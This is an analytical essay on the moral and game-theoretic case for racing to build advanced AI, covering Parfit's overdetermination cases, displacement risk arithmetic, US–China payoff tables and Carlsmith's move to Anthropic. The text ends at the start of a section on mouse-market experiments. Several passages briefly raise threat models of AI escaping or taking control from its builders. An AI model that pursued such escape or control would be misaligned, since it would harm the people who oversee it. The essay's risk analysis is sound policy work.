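Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, which sounds like a terrible excuse. Philosophers call a death like this overdetermined, meaning that more than one act was enough to cause it.

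Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if that act makes no difference by itself. He also considered acts that each make a very small difference. In his Harmless Torturers case, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts just as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim on his own.

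He soon changed his mind about the gunmen. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, still says that the two men together act wrongly, because together they could have spared the victim. But neither man makes the victim's life any shorter than the other man would have made it. Judged by all the facts, then, neither does wrong as an individual. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe:

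- If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, and each is as guilty as a successful murderer.
- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each is to blame for the agreement, because it made the other man more likely to shoot.
- If there was no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot, blame depends on why they did it, for example whether they were obeying orders.

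The excuse has little chance of working except in the last case, and AI developers are rarely in that position. None can be certain that its rivals will succeed. Each developer's progress also gives the others a reason to hurry, so two companies that build because of each other have something in common with the gunmen who agreed, even if the companies have never spoken.

Parfit also held that if people deserve blame at all, how much they deserve can't depend on luck. A developer that risks everyone's lives and happens to cause no harm would then be as much to blame as one that takes the same risk and causes a catastrophe.

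*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes a dispute over whether merely taking part in a harmful group matters. Frank Jackson thinks people who judge acts by their consequences needn't worry about mere participation. Ben Eggleston replies that Parfit was right to reject Jackson's sort of view in 1984, but that rejecting it commits Parfit to saying that mere participation matters. Eggleston thinks this conflicts with Parfit's reasons for denying that each member of a group gets a fixed share of the credit for what the group does.

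Complicity is probably a real objection to joining a dangerous industry, but it seems too weak to rule out joining if that would save lives. Parfit (2016) argued that a person should try to minimise the total number of people harmed by everyone's combined actions. On that view, a careful developer may do something dangerous to keep a reckless one from doing worse, but it also has to count any danger it adds to what the reckless one already poses.

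### If everyone may use the excuse

Glover points out that if the excuse works for weapons scientists, it also works for contract killers and gas-chamber attendants, since someone else would always take the job. If it worked for AI companies, ten of them could each point to the other nine, and none would be responsible for what it built.

Drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, Glover thinks it is less useful than it looks to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, because the answer depends on how we describe the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be dreadful. But George's act is to take a weapons job that an equally qualified chemist would otherwise take, and if everyone in his position did that, the world would have about as many chemical weapons as before.

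Insisting on the simpler description and ignoring what other people will do can lead to disaster. Glover gives the example of a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be good if every state disarmed, and is then destroyed because no other state did. The reply that China will build AI anyway relies on the same fear.

Fairness gives a different reason to do one's part. Lyons compares voting to helping push a car uphill, where it seems wrong to let other people do all the work. Glover accepts this for the car, because anyone who stops pushing makes it harder for the rest, but not for voting, since staying home doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that someone who cares about fairness may think free-riding is wrong even when it burdens nobody. In any case, restraint in AI is more like pushing the car, because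 a company that builds while others hold back takes their customers and makes it harder for them to keep holding back.

Parfit's draft helps explain how a group can do wrong even when every member has a good excuse. Each person may be doing the best he can, given what the others are doing, although together they could do much better. Blame falls only on individuals, so there may be nobody to blame. But because they could do better together, everyone has a reason to look for an agreement. The excuse therefore covers building AI at most, and not lobbying against a treaty that a developer's rivals would have signed.

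Parfit adds that if holding back alone would do no harm, even the slightest chance that enough others will do the same is a reason to hold back. Those who argue that AI would otherwise end up in worse hands will answer that holding back alone is harmful, because it lets the worse builder win. The right choice then depends on how likely the others are to hold back too, and each side's choice may change the other's.

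### Whether the replacement is complete

Glover resists the excuse by looking for differences it ignores. A scientist who turns down a weapons job could do useful research instead, while his replacement might not have done anything useful otherwise. A principled refusal may slightly lower the standing of such work among other scientists, and it leaves him free to campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. He could take the job and deliberately work slowly, but he would have to deceive his employers for years, and Glover thinks it is hard to confine dishonesty to one part of a life.

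Williams distrusts such arguments. He suspects that people sometimes believe in remote effects only because doing so leads to a respectable answer, and he thinks George's decision is too private to set an example. Glover admits that refusing doesn't always have such effects, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no hope of other work might do best to take the job.

If a leading AI company refused to build AI, though, it would be news around the world, and its engineers could work on something else. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese laboratories learn from the American models just ahead of them, the company's absence would also slow its rivals.

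An even bigger difference is that George's laboratory has only one job to fill, so if he takes it, the keener chemist can't. More than one country can build AI, so an American project may only add a second danger to the Chinese one.

Suppose an American project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a Chinese rival has a 90 percent chance of building its own system, which would have a 12 percent chance of causing one. If the Americans refrain, the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent of 12 percent, or 10.8 percent.

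| What happens | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The Americans refrain | 10.8% |
| The Americans build, and this stops the Chinese project | 10% |
| The Americans build, the Chinese are still 90% likely to build, and the risks are independent | 19.7% |
| The same, but whenever the American system would cause a catastrophe, the Chinese one would too | 11.8% |

In the third row, the world avoids disaster only if both projects turn out safe, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.892, or about 80.3 percent. The American project is safer than the Chinese one, but building it as well nearly doubles the danger. The excuse therefore works only if the American project replaces the Chinese one rather than competing with it.

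With independent risks, the American project has to do nearly all of the displacing. If q is the chance that China builds after the Americans have built, the total risk is

10% + (90% × 12% × q)

This is below 10.8 percent only if q is below about 7 percent, so American building would have to cut China's chance of building from 90 percent to below that level. A much safer American project would not have to cut it as much. If the project's risk were 5 percent, it would have to cut China's chance only to about 51 percent, and if its risk were 2 percent, only to about 75 percent.

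The last row of the table covers the case where both projects might fail for the same reason, perhaps because nobody knows how to control such a system. An extra builder then adds much less danger, but still some.

This also affects a more modest defence, that the American company makes the Chinese project safer without stopping it, for instance by publishing its safety research. If the risks are independent, that research would have to cut the Chinese risk from 12 percent to about 1 percent for American building to make the world safer. If the failures overlap completely, a cut to just under 10.9 percent would be enough. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI come mostly from ignorance that all builders share can therefore defend adding a careful builder much more easily than someone who thinks each new project adds a separate risk.

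### What a sound rejoinder would allow

A developer that can show its project would replace a more dangerous one has a lesser-evil defence, under which an act that would normally be wrong is permissible because it prevents something worse. On a strict view of this defence, the developer may build only if its project improves on the rival's, must stop if the rival stops, and gains no right to the profits.

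The case for requiring an improvement is that nothing else in the defence justifies the danger. Being safer than the rival may not be enough. If the captain will free the other captives if Jim shoots one, Jim may not shoot three and defend himself by saying that seventeen are still alive. Similarly, a developer that could cut its risk from 10 percent to 6 percent by waiting a year can't defend going ahead now by pointing to a rival at 12 percent, unless the rival would use that year to build the AI first.

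A strict consequentialist would say that this asks too much. If the outcome would be the same either way, building does no harm, and George might as well take the job for his children's sake. That seems right in principle, but nobody can know that two AI projects are equally dangerous, because nobody can reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 10.8 percent one. People who run AI companies are also likely to think they are the careful ones, so it is sensible to require a clear margin as protection against wishful thinking.

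A government that relies on the security version may also object that catastrophic accidents aren't the only harm that counts. If it fears domination by its rival, it could accept a somewhat higher risk of accident to avoid it. This objection is reasonable, but the government then has to say how likely domination is and how bad it would be.

The duty to stop seems to follow from the excuse itself. If the rival stops, the American project no longer prevents anything and creates a 10 percent risk where there would have been none. The excuse fails even before the rival stops if the rival becomes unlikely enough to build. Even if American building would certainly displace the Chinese project, it reduces the danger only while China's chance of building is above about 83 percent, since 83 percent of the Chinese project's 12 percent risk is about 10 percent. A developer that relies on the excuse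 should therefore want to know whether the rival is slowing down and welcome anything that might make the rival stop.

Even if a rival stopped, it might restart in secret, or a third country might carry on. A developer could reasonably ask for inspections before it stopped and insist on being free to restart if someone cheated. It might also say that AI's medical benefits justify building even without a rival, but then it is relying on the benefit argument again, and no longer on the excuse that someone else will build it.

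Profits are harder to excuse. A developer who builds AI only to prevent something worse doesn't need to get rich from it, and the hope of getting rich gives him a reason to exaggerate how dangerous his rivals are. He also isn't entitled to the money just because a rival would otherwise have made it.

The defence still has to allow some payment. George can't work for nothing, and a company that offers investors no return may never raise the money to displace anyone. If investors would fund the project for a return of 10 percent a year, the defence can justify that 10 percent as a cost of preventing the greater harm, but not a further 40 percent. Owners may have a right to the rest under ordinary property law or because of the value of what they sell, but they would have to argue for it separately, against claims like those Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make on behalf of everyone else.

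### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he left a large grant-making organisation in late 2025 for a company he considers very dangerous. He went to help design the constitution, a document describing the character and behaviour that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should have. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* confirms that he now does this work.

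Carlsmith thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify developing it. In his view, the only viable justifications rely on the possibility that somebody else will develop it anyway. He considers many justifications of this kind bad, such as wanting to be "part of the action".

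His defence of Anthropic rests mainly on the good things a leading company can do more easily than outsiders, such as doing safety research on the most advanced models, publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He doesn't claim that other companies build less because Anthropic exists, and he counts its contribution to the race as a harm. He thinks the good probably outweighs this harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do any of these things if doing so would seriously hurt its business.

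This resembles the case of the extra builder who makes the others safer, so a lot depends on how much the companies' failures would overlap and how much the others learn from Anthropic. Carlsmith doesn't estimate either. He says he feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but notes that this comparison has to include what its staff would do instead.

Carlsmith's own job raises a separate question, because one person can do good in a harmful organisation. He accepts that an employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, but thinks safety work can be an exception, even at companies more likely than Anthropic to do net harm. He argues that he is especially well suited to his job, not, as the older chemist does, that a worse person would take it if he refused. He relies mostly on intuition about whether it is permissible to work for a harmful institution even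 when the consequences are good. His intuition that some people he knows are right to do so is reasonably strong, but Williams would want to know more.

One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay reads like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. The commenter thought Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing the company, perhaps by working for an international treaty to restrain all the developers. Another reader replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently.

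The first reader is partly unfair, since Carlsmith discusses working for restraint from outside and argues that companies can promote it from within. But the complaint resembles Glover's point about what else the scientist could do. Carlsmith says he won't explain how he compared his other options, so readers can't check what may be the most important step in his decision.

Carlsmith comes close to accepting that Anthropic has a duty to stop if its rivals do. He wants it to support a joint effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know much more about how to do it safely, but he doesn't think it should shut down alone at present. Someone might object that the race is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if everyone held back, so Anthropic should do what it wants the others to do. Carlsmith replies that some developers have made clear that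 they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't make them hold back. That may be true of those developers, but others could still be open to persuasion.

He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers asked what would have to happen first, and one quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic and was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would lead to regulation and similar pauses elsewhere, or whether people would laugh and carry on racing. That question is sensible, but answering it depends heavily on the judgement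 of people who would lose money by stopping.

Carlsmith faces the same conflict of interest. A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might one day suggest that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real and said he really didn't want it to lead him to increase the risk. But he considered the sum too large to turn down casually. He mentioned donations, his family, and the freedom to change jobs or fund his own projects, and said his best guess was that he should accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

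These are ordinary reasons for wanting money, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that the danger from other developers entitles him to it. The company could avoid much of the conflict by paying him the same amount in cash. He raises this option for safety staff and for everyone at AI companies, but says he isn't sure which policy would be best.

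## Game models of two countries deciding whether to race

The US and Chinese governments watch each other, and what China does may depend on what it sees the United States doing. People who reply that China will build AI anyway treat its decision as settled. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices in which each side's best move depends on the other's.

In a game model, payoffs are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each player. In most models of an AI race between countries, the players are governments and the payoffs measure national self-interest. These payoffs leave out harm to third countries, so the models can show at most that racing would be prudent, not that it is permissible.

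### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they begin with a table of how its supporters see the situation. In the version below, the players are the United States and China, and the American payoff comes first. A country that "holds back" doesn't race, but it may still build AI at a careful pace.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
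| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, because racing could win it a decisive strategic advantage. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for the United States, meaning it is better whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both countries race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners who each do better by informing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept quiet.

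James Pethokoukis raised this kind of objection in 2025 for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes his warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

In this prisoner's dilemma table, the United States should race even if it is certain that China will hold back, so the argument for racing doesn't depend on the premise that China will race. Someone who says Americans must race *because* the Chinese will implies a different game, in which Americans could stop if the Chinese did.

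### Why racing may pay less

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a payoff of 2 is too high when both countries race. Besides misuse, war and AI escaping human control, they warn of two slower routes to catastrophe. Rapid disruptions could weaken society until it collapses, or competition could lead people to gradually hand over control to AI systems.

The five dangers depend on largely different assumptions, so ruling out one does not rule out most of the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If racing doubled each risk to 10 percent, that chance would rise to about 41 percent.

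Supporters of racing often answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study and, eventually, to do some of the research. This is partly right, but better research on making AI follow instructions would directly address only the danger of AI escaping control. The other dangers require laws, treaties and time for people to adjust. A test that reveals a dangerous model is also of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping, and if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long with each generation of models. The supporters' point fits better with Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, but a country in a close race can't pause.

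For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower each country's payoff when both race from 2 to 1. With that change alone, each country still does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other races and 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back. So they also question whether a country that races alone would get 4.

Winning would be worth less if the winner couldn't dominate anyone. Dominance might require a very large lead, which a rival could shrink by stealing the winner's model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while stopping the best-funded government hackers takes level 5. A desperate rival could also sabotage the winner's data centres or fire missiles at them. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might produce a decisive lead before anyone could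 react, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI and so fail to dominate anyone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the lone racer's payoff to 3:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### How much racing has to provoke the rival

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 either way, but if China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. An American president who thought China had some fixed chance of racing, whatever the United States did, should still race.

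The case for holding back in this table therefore depends on China being more likely to race if the United States does. Let q₀ be the chance that China races if the United States holds back, and q₁ the chance that it races if the United States races. The expected American payoffs are

holding back: 3(1 − q₀) + 0 × q₀ = 3 − 3q₀

racing: 3(1 − q₁) + 1 × q₁ = 3 − 2q₁

Holding back is better when 2q₁ is greater than 3q₀, or

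q₁ > 1.5 × q₀

Suppose American racing would raise the chance that China races from 0.4 to 0.7. Holding back is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so the United States should hold back. If racing raised the chance only to 0.5, racing would be worth 2, so it would be the better choice. If China were more than two-thirds likely to race even if the United States held back, racing would be the better choice even if it made China certain to race.

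The same calculation works for each stage of their argument, including a final table in which they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5:

| Payoffs | Holding back is better if | Value of holding back and of racing when q₀ = 0.4 and q₁ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The supporters' table | q₁ > 0.5 + 1.5q₀ | 1.8 and 2.6 |
| A race between both is worth 1 | q₁ > q₀ + 0.33 | 1.8 and 1.9 |
| Racing alone is also worth only 3 | q₁ > 1.5q₀ | 1.8 and 1.6 |
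| Joint restraint is also worth 5 | q₁ > 2.5q₀ − 1 | 3.0 and 1.6 |

Even in the supporters' table, holding back can be better than racing if racing makes the other country sufficiently more likely to race. If the other country has a 0.1 chance of racing when the first holds back (q₀) and a 0.7 chance when the first races (q₁), holding back is worth 2.7 to the first country and racing is worth 2.6. The usual proof that racing dominates assumes that neither country's choice affects the other's.

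The 1.5 figure is not an estimate, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters much. If a race between both countries were worth 2 instead of 1, with the other payoffs still 3, 3 and 0, holding back would be better only if racing more than tripled China's chance of racing. If it were worth 0.5, multiplying that chance by more than 1.2 would be enough.

The payoff for holding back alone, which is 0 in every version, also seems too low. If theft and sabotage would keep an American lead from being decisive, they would do the same to a Chinese lead, and falling behind would be less terrible than supporters of racing fear. If this payoff were 1 in the 3, 3, 1, 0 version, holding back would be better whenever racing makes China even slightly more likely to race.

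Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect American racing to convince Chinese leaders that they need to race to protect themselves and that mutual restraint is hopeless. Their payoffs fit this expectation because China gains nothing by racing if the United States holds back and gains 1 by racing if the United States races. But a rival that is far behind might give up instead, or Chinese leaders might already have decided for domestic reasons. They might also doubt that the United States was holding back while American companies kept releasing better models. It seems plausible that American racing makes China more likely to race, with each side reasoning that it should race because the other does, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

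### The stag hunt

In the final table, each country gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Each country now does best by matching what the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. If China has a fixed chance of racing, the United States does better on average by holding back as long as that chance is below two-thirds.

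This is a much better result for opponents of racing, but the full rise from 3 to 5 would require the two countries to agree on something. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the rise by the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, such as shared safety rules and more time for research. Countries that merely happen not to race won't get all of those benefits.

Modellers at RAND, an American research organization, have studied both kinds of game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, account for the returns countries earn along the way and their beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes a series of games and finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. The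 kind of game depends on the payoffs, so calling the race a prisoner's dilemma doesn't establish how dangerous it is.

### Why competitors cut corners

The tables assume that racing makes AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen even if every competitor understands the danger. Many later models start from the one in this paper.

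In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

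If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible abilities. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 each choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five such enemies choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If the two teams disliked each other half as much, they would both choose full safety.

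Once the two less hostile teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42 percent, because a leader with a close competitor will cut corners to stay ahead. This suggests that openness may not calm a race, but teams in this model can't make agreements. Under an agreement, inspectors could confirm that one team had stopped, which would give its competitor a reason to stop too, rather than a reason to cut corners.

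Armstrong and his co-authors exclude enmity above 1, so no team in their model would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model also doesn't let a team regard a disaster as worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models relax this second restriction, and the change matters a lot.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that supporters of racing make: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race is too dangerous to want.

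The first risk is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, and might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this risk. China could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States could keep its project secret, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres and the number of staff. Or China could expect to win, which requires a race too close to leave time for safety. Spying doesn't easily solve the problem either, because the United States loses its lead if China can steal the technology, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

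Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays made an influential case for racing. They write that he seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war.

The next danger is loss of control, because an AI that can defeat any army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a military lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Improvement that fast would leave little time to test whether the methods for controlling one system still work on the next.

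Even an obedient AI could defeat the purpose of an American victory. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too. A president or chief executive could use it to stage a coup. If the reason for beating China is to protect liberal democracy, a project that secretly gives a few people such power is poorly suited to that goal.

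The argument is strong because two of these dangers, and some risk of a Chinese attack, would remain even if China held back. This makes the situation a stag hunt. A danger that arose only when both sides raced would lower their joint payoff without making it less tempting to race alone.

It also depends heavily on the assumption that governments want security more than dominance. A government that only wants to survive has little to gain from racing against a rival that has stopped, but one that wants to rule the world has much to gain and might accept the risks.

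Katzke and Futerman admit that a government concerned only with its own survival could sometimes choose to build. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If being at China's mercy is as bad as extinction, building looks safer. But that calculation leaves out the risk that building leads to war or a coup at home. If that risk were an independent 12 percent, the total risk to the United States from building would be about 21 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent risk from holding back.

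A race can also happen even when it is bad for the participants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of countries. Above a certain market size, the companies in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So showing a government that a race is not in its interest may not prevent one if the government leaves the decision to companies.

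### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. The paper, which Dung co-authored, is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. In their model, a country either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which gives its AI a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the country wins. They take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys are compatible with many other figures.

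A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. W is the winner's advantage. If s is the chance that a country's own AI is safe and s′ the chance that its rival's is, the country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

A country that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win. How much more depends on σ, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. For two evenly matched countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lone racer wins about 82 percent of the time. The formula then gives these payoffs for one of the countries:

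| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. The game becomes a stag hunt at about C = 1.6, and from about C = 8.9 each country should pause whatever the other does.

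The second threshold is so high because one country's pause does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe if the other still races. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, that chance falls only to about 12 percent, while the pausing country's chance of a safe win drops from 42.5 to 18 percent. This is the strongest argument for racing against a country that is certain to race, and it holds unless catastrophe is far worse than losing.

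The thresholds fall if winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 with W = 0.7. They also fall if the outcome is less predictable, to about 0.8 and 2.2 with W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

When one country leads, the result can be what Roussel's team calls subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, this happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which makes the risk worthwhile for it. Supporters of racing have almost exactly this fear, that a responsible United States would pause and a less responsible China would race.

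A more basic problem with the model is that one country always builds superintelligence, even when both pause, so its "moratorium" is really an agreement to build carefully. σ is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but it only makes the winner harder to predict. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted. That could make it more attractive to a country that fears losing and less attractive to one that expects to win.

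C is also a matter of judgement. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction has C = 0 when W = 1, and in this model it should race. Someone who thinks that people under foreign domination could still live decent lives and perhaps win back their freedom should set C much higher. Roussel's team argues that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and cites petitions, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government has reached the threshold. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

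### Threatening sabotage

A country could also discourage its rival from racing by threatening to wreck its project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If either country tried to build superintelligence, the other would respond with covert sabotage, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical attacks on data centres.

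In the supporters' original table, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint is worth 3. If successful sabotage would reduce the lone racer's payoff to 0, racing alone is worth less on average than joint restraint when sabotage has more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. Sabotage also gives the country that holds back a better option than waiting for defeat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is worth studying but aren't sure that anyone should adopt it. Better algorithms and chips would keep making it easier to build advanced AI without an enormous data centre, so deterrence would probably delay advanced AI rather than stop it permanently. If companies secured their systems against hackers, governments could threaten them only with missiles. One government might wrongly conclude that the other had a secret project and attack the wrong building, or fail to realise that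 its own project had gone far enough to provoke an attack. Countries might also train their AI systems to fight each other, which seems unlikely to produce AI that doesn't seek power. Both deterrence and a race could lead to nuclear war, and they say they can't determine which is more likely to.

### What an agreement would have to survive

Most of these calculations concern a country deciding alone. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue about people who take every proposal for a pause to be unilateral. A supporter of a pause suggests that the United States negotiate an agreement with China that both sides can enforce. The opponent replies that China would destroy America if it paused unilaterally. The supporter keeps explaining the proposal and getting the same answer until somebody cuts the opponent's microphone.

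The opponent is a caricature, but real people share the confusion. The supporter quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the goal isn't for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at a round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

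If the United States pauses unilaterally, China might race while the United States holds back. Under an agreement that works, either both countries hold back or both race. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race in every version of the payoff table, including the one that supporters of racing would draw, where mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and a race is worth 2. It remains uncertain whether China would sign such an agreement and whether it would then cheat.

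*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Aschenbrenner calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The supporter in Alexander's dialogue answers that China is behind and so has more reason to accept a pause. That may be right, although in Roussel's model the country that is behind can also be the one that gambles. In any case, the United States can find out whether China would refuse by making an offer, and it can keep building while it waits for a reply.

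If China were certain to race whatever happened, racing would be the better choice in all of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables. They decline to say whether racing would then be right, because extinction might be much worse than Chinese dominance and their payoffs may not reflect that. They also consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that the two countries aren't yet in a full race.

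Cheating is a harder problem. Suppose China breaks the agreement, and there is a chance v that the United States finds out in time to race as well. In the supporters' table, cheating is worth 4(1 − v) + 2v, or 4 − 2v, compared with 3 for compliance, so China does better by complying if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. In the version where racing alone is worth 3 and a race between both is worth 1, any chance of detection deters cheating.

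Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be close to perfect. They illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 each for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a race and 0 for holding back alone. A country that thinks its rival has a fixed chance q of cheating expects 10 − 10q from complying and 2 − q from racing, so it should comply unless q is above 8/9 (about 89 percent). This threshold is high mainly because joint restraint is worth 10. Someone less worried about a race would value restraint less and need much better inspections.

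Inspections can themselves reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research which finds that agreements work best when inspectors can easily distinguish a weapon from civilian technology, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, but they expect a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a country could keep its military systems elsewhere. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. The distinction between superintelligence projects and ordinary AI is already less clear than they suggest, since companies that hope to build superintelligence also make ordinary commercial AI, often with the same kind of equipment.

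Their first assumption also makes timing a serious problem. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only because AI improves extremely fast, a country that discovers cheating a few months late may have no chance to respond. An agreement would therefore have to limit steps that inspectors can see long before it is too late to respond, such as building the largest data centres or starting the largest training runs.

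## Experiments and surveys on the "someone else will" excuse

Game models can show what a government should do if it believes its rival will race, but not how people with such a belief behave. Economists have tested this on volunteers, using real money and a real harm, often the death of a mouse. None of the experiments below involved AI, but they put people in the position that the China reply describes, where refusing to do harm may not prevent it. Opinion polls are closer to the subject, because some pollsters have asked Americans whether they want AI rules even if the country's competitors benefit.

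### Selling a mouse's life

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Several hundred people took part, according to BioEdge. As Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) explains, some decided alone whether to take €10 and let their mouse die. Others bargained with a single buyer, and the mouse died if the two agreed. A third group traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

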